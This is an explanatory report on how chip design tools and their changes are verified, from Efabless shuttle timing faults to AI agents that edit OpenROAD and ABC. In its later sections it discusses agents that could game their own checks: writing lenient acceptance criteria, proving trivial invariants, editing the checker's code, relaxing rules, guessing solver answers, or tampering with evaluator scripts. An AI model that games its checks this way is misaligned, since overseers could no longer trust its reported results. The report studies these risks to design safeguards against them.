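The chips could be at least partly salvaged. Matt Venn, an engineer who teaches chip design, had access to the whole layout, so he could work out what was happening. He planned to bypass the faulty set-up with a separate microcontroller that would feed the settings into the chain. He later commented under the Hackaday article that his MPW-1 chips were "working pretty well".

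### The second shuttle fails in a similar way

Efabless found the fault in the second shuttle, MPW-2, before manufacture. It delayed the run and updated Caravel to remove the timing violations in the clock network. Project owners could check their own designs for the same fault but could not correct them on that run.

The new chips still had trouble with their pins. DiCorpo's *Monday MPW-2 Update* (September 2022) reported that only 4 of 17 chips allowed full configuration. DiCorpo's next update, a week later, reported 4 of 18 and said that many of the others could configure 70% to 85% of their pins. The best supply voltage for configuring the pins varied from chip to chip. That pattern fits a hold margin so thin that small manufacturing differences decide whether a chip works.

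This time Efabless used a commercial timing program from Synopsys. It found one hold violation in the shift register, which agreed with the laboratory tests, but none of the others the engineers expected. Simulations did not reproduce the faults either. The Synopsys program was still using wire data from OpenRCX, an open-source extraction tool. Efabless was preparing to replace that data with the output of a Synopsys extractor and was still running the analysis at additional corners. DiCorpo's update does not settle whether the wire data, the missing corners or something else hid the remaining violations. But a second checking program is only partly independent if it gets its inputs from the first set of tools.

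Efabless then revised Caravel's RTL, timing constraints and final signoff, this time using both open-source and proprietary tools. It also asked everyone with a design on a later shuttle, MPW-7, to run a new top-level timing check for hold violations between large blocks, or between those blocks and Caravel's management core, as DiCorpo explained. Designs would be eligible for selection only if their owners completed this and one other task. The check addressed a known gap in OpenLane, which did not support timing analysis across the boundaries between separately built blocks, according to its *Hierarchical chip design (with macros)*. Two blocks could each pass without anything in the standard flow checking the path between them.

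The shuttle's automatic entrance test did not fill this gap. *Running precheck and getting the design ready for tapeout*, a user's log from August 2023, shows fourteen checks, none for timing. The hold problem lasted through the first four shuttles, according to the episode notes of The Amp Hour, an electronics podcast.

The fault in Caravel also delayed paying customers. Efabless sold places on commercial runs under the name chipIgnite, and these projects used Caravel too, a part of the chip that the customers had not designed. After the MPW-2 results, Efabless told customers from the April and June 2022 runs that it would resubmit their projects to the foundry with a corrected Caravel. It paid for an accelerated tape-out and aimed to have chips back in early 2023.

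### How a waiver works

Suppose a company buys a memory block from a supplier and places it on a chip in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. DRC finds two metal-1 wires inside the block that are 0.135 micrometres apart, but the rule requires at least 0.140. The company can't simply move a wire, because it bought the block as a finished layout, which the supplier guarantees only if it is unchanged.

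The supplier or the chip company then requests a waiver, naming the rule, showing where the violation is and arguing that the shapes will print reliably anyway, perhaps because the same block already works in other chips. For a manufacturing rule, the foundry decides, because it wrote the rule and knows how much margin its limit contains. It may refuse, accept the violation for one chip only, or accept it wherever the block appears. Often the customer has to accept the risk of a lower yield.

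Somebody must then record the decision in a form that software can use, or every later run will report the same violation as an open error. A useful record contains the name of the rule, the cell where the violation occurs, the exact shape of the error, and who approved it and why. Some teams keep these records in a separate file, while others draw them on a special layer of the layout so that they stay with the block.

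On the next run, the checking program applies the rule as usual and compares each violation with the records. If the rule, the cell and the shape all match, it moves the violation to a list of waived errors; otherwise the violation stays open. The engineers have to decide how close a match must be. A strict setting brings back reviewed violations after a trivial edit to the block, but a new and more serious error in the same place can be waived under the old approval if the setting is loose.

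Reused blocks often bring many waivers. Memory designers often pack their cells more tightly than the general rules allow, by agreement with the foundry, because the area saved in one cell is multiplied across millions of copies. A block may also break rules that were added after its designers finished it. Every copy of a block repeats its violations. If a block has 12 waived violations and a chip contains 40 copies, DRC produces 480 errors that somebody has already accepted. An engineer who had to read all of them by hand could easily miss a new one.

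A design team doesn't need a waiver when the foundry has written an exception into the rule itself, as SkyWater did for six named cells. The team sets its own timing constraints and can accept a small timing violation without asking the foundry. A waiver for a manufacturing rule at least goes through someone who doesn't share the team's deadline.

### Who approves the tape-out?

Finally, a person or small group reviews the reports, waivers and open issues, and decides whether to send the file. They are usually short of time. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that three-quarters of the projects in the 2024 survey were behind schedule, and Siemens EDA found in 2026 that most projects still were.

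Efabless's updates from autumn 2022 show such a decision in progress. With the corrected Caravel "close to final release", DiCorpo reported that the RTL and the gate-level simulation were clean. The remaining LVS problems and timing violations were each in single digits. The LVS problems all concerned power routing, and the timing violations were all in one block. The programs could count and locate these errors, but the engineers had to decide whether to repair each one, waive it or postpone the release.

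The chip had two versions, one of them for a variant of SkyWater's process with an extra kind of memory. In early November the engineers reviewed the wire estimates for that variant and decided its timing signoff needed more work, as DiCorpo reported on 7 November. They sent the other version ahead for MPW-6 and MPW-7.

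## How do chip companies decide whether to trust a changed tool?

Signoff checks one design at a time. A clean result for one chip is weak evidence about the next chip designed with the same tool, and even weaker if the tool has changed. Chip companies therefore evaluate tools separately. Foundries certify tools for their manufacturing processes. Design teams try new versions on old designs before relying on them, and avoid changing versions mid-project. Makers of car and aircraft electronics also follow written rules about which tools need extra evidence.

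### Certification by the foundry

TSMC runs a certification programme for EDA tools and gives selected vendors technical information about its processes so they can validate their tools. In April 2026 it listed thirteen of these partners, including Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens but not the OpenROAD Initiative.

What TSMC tests depends on what the tool does. A circuit simulator, for example, has to be accurate. In April 2026, Siemens announced that its Solido simulator had certificates for four of TSMC's most advanced processes. According to Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* (2026), such a certificate means that the simulator's results match real silicon closely enough for designers to base decisions on them, and has nothing to do with features or benchmark scores. Siemens also says the results were compared with TSMC's own physical models, which is a slightly weaker claim because the models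 could be wrong about the silicon. It doesn't disclose how large an error TSMC allows. Certification for two of these processes had earlier taken months of joint work, according to Siemens (2025).

A foundry can check a layout tool by examining the layouts it produces. New Electronics' *Siemens extends support of multiple IC design solutions for TSMC's latest processes* describes how Aprisa, a placement and routing tool, was certified for 5- and 4-nanometre processes. Aprisa had to complete the full physical flow and produce results that passed DRC, LVS, timing and power checks. These are signoff checks applied to test designs instead of a product. A tool that passes has handled the test designs correctly, but the customer has to hope that its own design is similar enough to them.

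The checking programs must also be certified. Electronic Specifier's *Siemens and TSMC collaborating on certification and design solutions* lists Siemens' DRC and LVS programs as certified for three advanced processes.

TSMC's approval is valuable to a vendor, but customers can start using a tool before it is certified. In July 2026, Siemens' *EDA foundry ecosystem solutions*, a table of tools and processes, marked some combinations as certified and others as work in progress. Where its Aprisa tool had no certificate yet, Siemens offered to supply the set-up files itself.

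### Trials on old designs and frozen versions

A design team can also check how a new version behaves on its own kind of chip by running the old and new versions on a finished design and comparing the results. Samizo-AITL's *How to Use OpenLane Without Breaking It*, one engineer's guide, recommends keeping one fixed installation of open-source tools as the reference and testing new ones beside it.

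*Does Managing Tools as if they are IP Make Sense?* (Simon, 2015) reports that chip companies spend a lot of effort on such comparisons. Even a minor update can contain a subtle change to an algorithm that affects every later step. Fixing a bug can also cause trouble if the team has already compensated for it. Suppose a timing program reports delays that are 5% too short, and the team adds a 5% margin to compensate. If the vendor then corrects the program without telling anyone, the team will count the same 5% twice and waste area and power on speed it doesn't need.

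Simon writes that a team in the middle of a project would never willingly change even the version of a tool, and that practically the only reason to do so is a fault that stops the work. Simon was introducing a product for managing tool versions, and so had a reason to stress the danger. But vendors complain about the same habit. In *Version Control* (Sperling and Mutschler, around 2013), Mike Gianfagna of the EDA company Atrenta says that most customers lock their tools for each chip, so they may wait six months to adopt a version that is faster and has fewer bugs. Siemens likewise recommends moving to new versions gradually, at a pace that fits existing tape-out schedules.

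A freeze prevents surprises late in a project and gives other users time to find faults in the new version, but it also preserves the faults of the old one. A team that had frozen an early OpenLane version from the first SkyWater shuttle would have kept that version's broken timing check.

### Checking every output or vouching for the tool

These practices follow two strategies. One is to check every output, as signoff does, and not worry much about how the tool produced it. The other is to gather evidence about the tool in advance and then rely on its outputs, as certification and trials do. Computer scientists have worked out both strategies in detail for compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run.

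The strongest way to vouch for a compiler is to prove it correct. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language. Leroy calls a compiler verified if it comes with a formal proof that, for every source program, any program it outputs behaves like the source. The proof rules out only compilations that appear to succeed but produce a wrong program. The compiler may still stop with an error, and one that always did so would count as verified but be useless.

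Such a proof applies to one version of the compiler. Even a minor change means redoing at least part of the proof. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman warned in *Translation Validation* that this tends to "freeze" a compiler's design and discourages improvements. They proposed comparing the output with the input after each run instead, which they called translation validation.

Their example is a small program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number. Given 3 and 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler translates this program into a loop in C. Each pass through the loop tests whether the previous number was 1 or less, then either reads a new number or subtracts one, and finally outputs and stores the result. Partway through a pass, the C program's variables don't match the original's because the C program has done only some of the steps. The method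 therefore compares the two programs at one point near the end of each pass.

The first part of the proof shows that the programs start in matching states, and the second shows that any pass that starts from matching states ends in matching states. Together, these cover runs of any length, including runs that never stop. If the compiler had written "0 or less" instead of "1 or less", the second part would fail, and the analysis program would return a sequence of steps in which the C program behaves differently from the original. The proof requires no knowledge of the compiler's internals, so its developers can change it as often as they like. Equivalence checking applies the same idea to synthesis.

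Translation validation requires trust in the validator instead of the compiler. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. This is worth doing when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. However, a validator must sometimes reject correct outputs, because no program can determine in every case whether two programs behave the same way.

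A rejection needn't stop the work. An optimiser takes a program and returns a better one in the same language, so the system can keep the original whenever validation fails. Logic optimisation in a chip tool works the same way, taking a netlist and returning another netlist. If a new heuristic produced a netlist that failed the equivalence check, the design flow could continue with the old one. The chip would be somewhat larger or slower than it could have been, but the bad heuristic would not make it incorrect.

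Researchers still use the method for new kinds of tools. *Latency-Preserving Rewrites and Translation Validation for Dynamic Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a program that rearranges the operations of a quantum computer. The program's rewriting rules came with proofs, but nothing guaranteed that it applied only those rules. So a checker, itself proved sound, compared the program's outputs with its inputs for 66 test circuits and accepted all 976 comparisons. These results cover only those 976 outputs, so a user who runs the program on a new circuit has to run the checker again.

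### Proof certificates

The producer of a result can make it easier to check by supplying evidence with it. For example, it takes some searching to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm this with a single multiplication. The factors serve as a certificate, and it doesn't matter whether the person who found them is honest or competent.

Researchers applied this idea to software in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. A program's supplier also provides a proof that the program obeys a stated safety rule, such as never touching another program's memory. The recipient runs a small proof checker before running the program. Leroy notes that the recipient then doesn't need to trust the supplier or verify the compiler. The original design for translation validation divided the work in the same way, with a complicated analysis program that searched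 for the proof and wrote it out, and a much simpler program that checked it. Pnueli and colleagues wanted the checker to be so simple that people could almost verify it by reading it.

The checker has to be simple because everything else depends on it. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* points out that a bug in the checker can be a security hole in the whole system, and recommends a small, readable program. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) uses certificates for compiled programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its system, EquiVM, produces a machine-checkable certificate for each program, and succeeded on every program the researchers tried.

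### The rules for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, combines both strategies. It requires extra evidence for only some tools, so the company first has to work out what would happen if the tool made a mistake. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains the two ratings used for this.

The first rating, tool impact, depends on whether a malfunction could put an error into the product or leave an existing one undetected. The tool gets TI1 if the company can argue that neither is possible, and TI2 otherwise. Siemens rates synthesis, simulation, placement and verification tools as TI2. The second rating, tool error detection, reflects confidence that something else would prevent or catch the mistake. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

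Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* sets out how the two ratings determine the tool confidence level. A TI1 tool is always at level TCL1. A TI2 tool with a detection rating of TD1, TD2 or TD3 is at TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, respectively. Tools at TCL1 need no further evidence, while tools at the other two levels need formal qualification.

In *What Is Automotive Tool Confidence Level 1?*, McLellan (2016) distinguishes tools that transform a design, which can introduce errors, from tools that verify it, which can only miss existing errors. Verification tools can still be the more dangerous of the two.

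Suppose a new version of a placement tool has a bug that sometimes makes two cells partly overlap. The bug damages the layout, so the tool is TI2. But the overlap will probably violate a DRC spacing rule or join two nets that should be separate, which LVS checks for. Another bug might place two connected cells too far apart. The long wire delays the signal, and timing analysis will report negative slack if the path becomes too slow. The team can argue for TD1 for these errors, which gives TCL1, so the placement tool needs no qualification.

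Now suppose the bug is in the timing program. The slow-logic path in the earlier example had a setup slack of −0.065 ns. If the program leaves out 0.085 ns of the delay, it will report a slack of +0.02 ns. DRC, LVS and equivalence checking will all correctly pass, because the bug hasn't changed any shape in the layout and none of them calculates delays. The team will discover the error when finished chips fail at 1,000 MHz. Because no later check would catch the mistake, the timing program is TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3, and it has to be qualified.

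The team could improve the detection rating by running a second timing program, but this helps less if both programs use the same wire data, as they did on the second SkyWater shuttle. The placement tool's exemption also depends on the timing program, since a misplaced cell can go unnoticed if the timing program is wrong. A company that changes both tools at once can't rely on its old argument for trusting either.

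The competitors Cadence and Siemens lean towards different strategies. Cadence aims for TCL1 by documenting flows in which other steps catch a tool's errors. McLellan, writing on Cadence's site, expected this work to cover more than 30 tools and to be evaluated by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. Siemens accepts that checks within a flow can justify TCL1, but warns that even a slight difference between the certified flow and the customer's voids the certification. It prefers to test each tool directly, and repeats the tests as new versions come out. It rejects relying on an audited development process because people don't always follow the process.

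Siemens also criticises qualification reports presented as covering all future versions of a tool. New versions bring new features and uses, so someone must at least re-examine the argument and may have to repeat the certification. If an AI agent edited the tool every day, someone would have to re-examine the argument every day. An exemption based on later checks is easier to keep, provided the agent's edits don't touch those checks and the checks would catch the new kinds of error.

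DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, relies on a companion document, DO-330, for its rules on tools. Validas notes that DO-330 has five qualification levels, while ISO 26262 has three confidence levels. The strictest DO-330 level applies to tools that could put an error into the most critical software on an aircraft. Both standards share the basic principle that a developer needs to qualify a tool only when it replaces or automates required work and nobody verifies the output.

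### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians recently used these ideas to check a proof too long for ordinary review. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At five seconds a line, one person would need about twelve working years to read it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

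Under the theorem, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half, apart from a known series of exceptions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the two lines that state this in Lean. They rely on definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted those definitions. Alpöge therefore didn't choose the wording of the theorem that the proof had to establish. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly this one.

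The other requirement was a small proof-checking program that everyone could trust. In Lean, this program is called the kernel, and it accepts or rejects each step of every proof. It applies the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however clever the idea behind it was. The communities exported the proof to a plain data file, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere with the checking, and ran several independently written checkers on it. Sutherland's file was about 62 gigabytes unpacked. One checker, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

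The communities had good reason to use more than one checker, although independent checkers can fail together. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published a false "disproof" of another famous conjecture, made with AI assistance, which exploited a bug in Lean's official kernel. The false proof also passed an older version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that nanoda did check the step that the official kernel had missed, but had a different bug that the proof also exploited. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the episode as evidence against independent checkers, and pointed out that there was no known case of one catching an error that had got past a main kernel. Two days later, de Moura weakened that objection by reporting that an AI system had found further bugs in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

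Joachim Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, tried both strategies from compiler research. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes first building a checker that justified every step in a simpler logical system, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He then turned to a checker with a single proof, made in advance, that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche and this proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche's guarantee still depends partly on that older program. The guarantee also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

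Computers took over checking the proof, but people still had to read the statement being proved. The communities' criteria came from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Its example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which certain equations have no solutions in positive whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. An expert would notice this in two lines of code, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and somebody has to check those before a proof would mean much.

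Checking a proof also doesn't verify the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in its written paper. The formal proof can still be correct. Similarly, an agent's description of its diff could be wrong even if every output of the modified tool passed its checks.

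Some chip tools have a requirement that fits in one sentence. A logic optimiser, for example, must return a netlist that computes the same function as the one it received. For a placement tool, the rule that no two cells may overlap is easy to state, but a good placement is much harder to define. Quality of results (QoR) covers wire length, speed, area and power, and an edit that improves one of these can make another worse.

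## What have AI agents changed in chip design tools, and what checked the changes?

A system that edits chip design tools has to check whether the modified tool still produces correct circuits and whether those circuits are any better. The systems researchers described in 2025 and 2026 all do this in a loop. An agent changes the source code, a script compiles the modified tool and runs it on test circuits, and the system keeps the change if the results improve and no check fails. People rarely read the changes while the loop is running, so the checks largely determine which ones are kept.

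*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, argues that a language model's unreliability need not reach the finished chip, because the model's output still has to pass deterministic checks by the compiler, the timing program and the DRC program. This argument works well for agents that only write scripts to run chip tools, but it is weaker for agents that edit the tools, since an edit might change the program that does the checking.

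### How AuDoPEDA edits OpenROAD

Ghose and colleagues at UC San Diego presented AuDoPEDA in January 2026. The system works in four stages: documentation, planning, localisation and execution.

OpenROAD has millions of lines of code and little documentation of how its modules depend on one another, so AuDoPEDA first writes its own. A parser splits the code into functions, records which functions call which, and links each scripting command to the C++ code that carries it out. A language model then writes a card for each piece of code, working up from the smallest functions to whole modules. Each card describes the code's role, its inputs and outputs, its settings, and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. AuDoPEDA then checks that every function named on a card exists and that the card agrees with the data types in the code. These checks catch invented functions but can miss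 a wrong explanation of a real function.

In the planning stage, AuDoPEDA receives a goal, such as shorter wires. It retrieves relevant cards, along with relevant research papers from two leading chip design conferences, and a language model combines them into a plan. The plan contains a hypothesis from the papers, the proposed change, the measurements to take, acceptance tests and the conditions for undoing the change.

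Localisation turns this plan into an ordered list of edits to particular files and functions. AuDoPEDA looks for the smallest set of edits that will carry out the plan and tries to limit their effect on other modules. It estimates that effect from how connected the code is and how often it has changed. For each edit, the list also specifies which test design to run, what to measure and which result counts as success.

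In the execution stage, a coding agent built on OpenAI's Codex makes the edits. If the build or a test fails, the agent tries to repair the code. Once a version works, the agent tries several variants in short runs that stop after rough routing, then runs the most promising ones through the complete flow. Failed attempts go back to the planner as examples of what to avoid.

### What AuDoPEDA rejects

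AuDoPEDA immediately rejects a change that introduces new DRC violations, worsens the worst slack by more than a set threshold, or causes a build or test failure. A change that passes these checks must also improve a combined score for wirelength, timing, density and the number of vertical connections between metal layers. Ghose and colleagues publish neither the threshold nor the weights in the score.

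The agent had permission to edit only three modules: global placement, detailed placement and the resizer. The paper doesn't explain what enforced this limit. The agent's scores came from parts of OpenROAD that it wasn't allowed to edit. The router reported wirelength and DRC violations, and the timing program, OpenSTA, reported slack and power. The DRC gate therefore relied on the router's own count of violations, whereas a foundry runs a separate program with its own rule file.

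The acceptance criteria in each plan are less independent, because a language model writes them along with the change they will be used to evaluate, and it could choose criteria that are easy to meet. The fixed gates would still apply, but they don't cover everything a plan might affect.

AuDoPEDA's fixed gates also differ from signoff because they compare the modified tool with the old one, whereas signoff compares a design with a limit. A design that already fails timing can therefore go on failing under these gates, as long as it doesn't get much worse.

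### Shorter wires in ten designs out of twelve

The agent rewrote the part of detailed placement that swaps cells to shorten the wires. A placement tool can't route every arrangement it considers, so it estimates the wire length for each net as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the net's pins. If the pins are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, and the estimate is 7. The estimate ignores crowding, and a wire that has to go around a crowded area can be much longer. The agent's version calculates the estimate in a first pass. In a second pass, it accepts swaps that slightly increase the estimate if they relieve crowding enough.

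Ghose and colleagues tested one unchanged diff on thirteen combinations of circuit and process. To set the density of each layout, they raised it in steps of five percentage points until routing failed, because crowding does the most harm near that point. The table shows the change in wire length after routing. ASAP7 and Nangate45 are academic design kits for 7 and 45 nanometres, and SKY130HD is a cell library for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process.

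| Circuit | ASAP7 | SKY130HD | Nangate45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aes | −2.99% | −3.92% | −5.49% |
| ibex | +0.52% | −0.60% | −0.09% |
| jpeg | −1.46% | no baseline | −1.96% |
| bp_fe | not tested | not tested | +1.94% |
| ariane133 | not tested | not tested | −3.93% |
| ariane136 | not tested | not tested | −5.96% |
| swerv_wrapper | not tested | not tested | −1.65% |

Wires became shorter in ten of the twelve comparable designs, by up to 5.96%, and longer in the other two. The average reduction was about 2.1%. The SkyWater version of jpeg has no baseline figure, presumably because only the modified tool could route it.

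Ghose and colleagues call the gain a "free lunch" because they saw no clear harm to clock period, power or area. That seems fair for the average design, but a team whose chip resembled bp_fe would be better off with the old code. That team could keep using it, because the agent added the new method as an optional mode.

### Faster clocks and lower power

For the clock-speed experiment, the agent edited global placement and the resizer. OpenROAD can already give extra weight to the nets on slow paths, which pulls their cells closer together. The agent added settings that cap this weight, concentrate it on the worst nets and increase it for long ones. It also limited how many repair passes may temporarily worsen timing before the resizer reverts to an earlier state. Finally, it added a setting that lets users choose between a more accurate and a faster wire model for the resizer's timing analysis.

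Ghose and colleagues then set target clock periods 50% shorter than usual for ariane136 and 15% shorter for the other three circuits. They compared the shortest period each layout could support.

| Design | Reported change | Unmodified tool (ns) | Agent's version (ns) | Target (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane136 | −10.0% | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.0 |
| ariane133 | −4.6% | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.4 |
| bp_fe | −3.4% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
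| swerv_wrapper | −1.4% | 2.19 | 2.16 | 1.7 |

All four designs became faster, but none reached its target. The worst slack of ariane136 improved from −0.78 to −0.41 ns, and a timing signoff at 3.0 ns would reject both layouts. The researchers deliberately set difficult targets, so the misses don't count against the agent. But they are an example of a change that passes a relative gate while the resulting design fails an absolute one.

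The power experiment had a clearer tradeoff. OpenROAD's resizer saves power by looking for cells to shrink along one path at a time. The agent's version ranks all cells in the design by power use and timing margin. It can also remove buffers and substitute cells that leak less current. Power fell in all nine test designs, by 1.9% to 19.4% (8.5% on average), but the clock period also rose in all nine, by 1.3% to 9.8% (4.0% on average).

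Ghose and colleagues consider the increase in clock period generally modest. Many teams would accept the result for ibex in SkyWater's process, where power fell by 19.4% and the clock period rose by 4.4%. Few would accept the result for aes in ASAP7, where power fell by only 1.9% and the period rose by 9.8%. A longer period means less slack, so either these designs had slack to spare or the timing threshold was loose. It is hard to tell which without knowing the threshold.

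Each experiment used its own diff, and the paper reports no run with all three applied together, so a single version of OpenROAD might not combine the shorter wires, faster clocks and lower power.

### The equivalence check was off

Ghose and colleagues ran the wirelength tests with the equivalence check in OpenROAD-flow-scripts off. According to OpenROAD's manual, this option checks that the logic is still correct after timing repair, a step that may copy gates or swap pins to speed up a path. The researchers don't say whether they turned the check off or left it at its default. Leaving it off would not be unusual, since OpenLane's equivalence step is off unless the user enables it, according to *Built-in Flows and their Configuration Variables*.

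The missing check probably mattered little for the wirelength diff, because moving a cell shouldn't change what it connects to. The check would be more useful in the other two experiments, where the agent edited the resizer, which adds, removes and replaces cells, but the paper doesn't give the setting for those runs. None of AuDoPEDA's fixed gates compares the circuit's logic before and after a change, and Ghose and colleagues list formal verification as future work.

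By July 2026, the San Diego group required a proof for some of its AI agent's edits. In *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) write that a successful build and better results are not enough to accept a change, because it may still introduce unsafe behaviour. For some edits, the agent also writes an invariant, a property that must always hold, and the system accepts the change only if a computer can check a proof of that invariant. For example, the invariant might be that a net's weight never exceeds its cap.

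The agent writes the code and also chooses which property to prove, whereas the statement in the Riemann proof came from definitions that other people had already vetted. The agent could therefore prove something true but trivial about its diff and leave the risky part unproved. The roadmap also says that such proofs cover only narrow numerical properties, and that memory errors and outdated assumptions between modules need other methods.

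### Accepted by whom?

Ghose and colleagues write that AuDoPEDA "can produce accepted patches", but "accepted" here means that the patches passed AuDoPEDA's own gates. The paper doesn't report that anyone submitted these patches to the OpenROAD project or that the project merged them. The researchers published the modified software separately, in a ready-to-run package.

They did send the project one pull request (a formal proposal to merge a change), but it corrected a wiring error in a test circuit, ariane133. The error had caused a macro, a large ready-made block such as a memory, to drop out of the netlist. Public test data can evidently contain mistakes too, and those mistakes carry over to any gate that uses the data.

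If the researchers had submitted the agent's diffs to OpenROAD, the changes would have gone through checks that they had not set up for the experiment. OpenROAD's documentation describes automatic regression tests that include designs from the shared manufacturing runs, and the project keeps adding more. A maintainer would also have had to decide whether to merge the code, though that decision would not have been entirely independent, because Kahng sits on the OpenROAD Initiative's board.

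### Self-Evolved ABC checks the logic after every edit

Yu and Ren of NVIDIA required every edit to pass equivalence checking. Their system, Self-Evolved ABC, published in April 2026, edits a customised copy of ABC that has more than 1.2 million lines of code in over 4,000 files. Three coding agents work in separate directories. One edits the code that chooses the order of optimisation steps, another edits the steps themselves, and the third edits technology mapping. A planning agent studies the results and decides which part to change next. All four agents run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

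To prepare for the first round, Yu and Ren wrote a tutorial on adding functions and commands to ABC, and an agent surveyed the code and earlier research projects. The agents planned the later rounds themselves.

In each round, the system compiles the edited program and runs it on the test circuits. An equivalence checker then compares every circuit before and after optimisation. This also works for circuits with registers, because the agents don't move logic across the registers. A single mismatch ends the round. The system measures the quality of the results only after the edit has passed.

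This order matters because a broken optimiser can appear to perform very well. If an edit made ABC delete a gate that the circuit needs, the netlist would become smaller and probably faster, so a system that measured only size and speed would keep the edit. Yu and Ren report that early rejection also saves money, and that more than 90% of the model's tokens (the units of text it processes) went to versions that pass. The whole project cost about $2,400 in model fees.

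The method is a form of translation validation, so each proof covers one output, not the program that produced it. The modified ABC might still make a mistake on a circuit outside the test set. A design team could catch such a mistake by running the equivalence check on its own circuits.

The checker's independence is less clear. Yu and Ren used `cec` and `dsat`, two commands in ABC, the program the agents were editing. They don't say whether they ran these commands in an unmodified copy of ABC. The agent that edited the optimisation steps worked in `src/base/abci`, a directory that also contains part of the equivalence checker's code in the public version of ABC. There is no sign that the agent changed the checker, but the division into directories would not by itself have prevented it from doing so.

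### An 8.3% gain and a rulebase that can change

Yu and Ren report the average quality of the results as a single number, where lower is better and the baseline is 1.00. Edits to one part alone lowered it to between 0.957 and 0.988, and edits to all three parts lowered it to 0.917, a gain of 8.3%. Worst slack improved by a similar average, about 8% to 9%.

The baseline scored 1.00, much better than ordinary ABC's 1.21, because it included existing research code that people had written. That improvement is larger than the one the agents added. Yu and Ren give averages but no count of circuits that got worse, so their result is harder to judge than those in the OpenROAD wirelength table. They also don't describe a separate set of circuits for the final test, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other designs.

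Written rules limit what each agent may change. If a rule keeps blocking edits that seem beneficial, the planning agent may propose relaxing it, within overall safety constraints. Yu and Ren don't explain who approves this. They want the system to be cautious in early rounds and take more risks later. The planning agent can also keep a mixed result, such as a circuit with fewer layers of logic but slightly more area, if it predicts that the edit will work well with changes elsewhere.

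People intervene only after more than ten attempts in a row fail to compile or fail the equivalence check. An edit that compiles and passes the equivalence check before then can enter the tool without anyone reading it.

### SATLUTION's answers can be checked separately

Yu and Ren took the idea of a strict correctness check from SATLUTION, an earlier NVIDIA system that improves SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true-or-false values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. Equivalence checkers rely on such solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave agents five solvers from a 2024 competition and had them write new versions over 70 rounds. Each version had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas before it moved on to harder ones. A program checked each reported solution by putting its values into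 the formula. When a version reported that there was no solution, it had to supply a proof, which a separate proof checker examined. The system discarded four versions that failed these answer and proof checks, 11 that crashed on some problems and 9 that became much slower.

The researchers built the checks by hand and wrote the initial rules before the agents started. In early trials without these rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed, and some agents tried to save time by guessing that a formula had a solution. The agents later extended the rules themselves, for example by banning coding patterns that had caused failures. The researchers withheld the competition's scoring formula for the first 33 rounds to discourage tricks aimed at the score. The best solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, which the agents had never seen, while the competition's winner solved 334 on the same machines.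 But the system was less autonomous than its description suggests, as Yu and colleagues found that the agents often struggled when left entirely alone and that people had to help with crashes, wrong answers and the overall strategy.

### ReviewDSE puts the evaluator off limits

An agent with free access to a tool's source code could also change the scripts that measure its results, bypass the legality checks or report numbers from an outdated version of the program. Zheng, Du and colleagues designed ReviewDSE to prevent this (*From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration*, 2026). It adapts OpenROAD's detailed placement to one chip design at a time rather than trying to improve the tool for everyone, so a bad edit would harm only that design.

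ReviewDSE divides the work between a Teacher, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and four Students, which run on GPT-5.4. The Teacher assigns each Student an approach. The Students edit private copies of the placement code, compile them and run the evaluator. The Teacher then reviews the results and selects which version to develop further.

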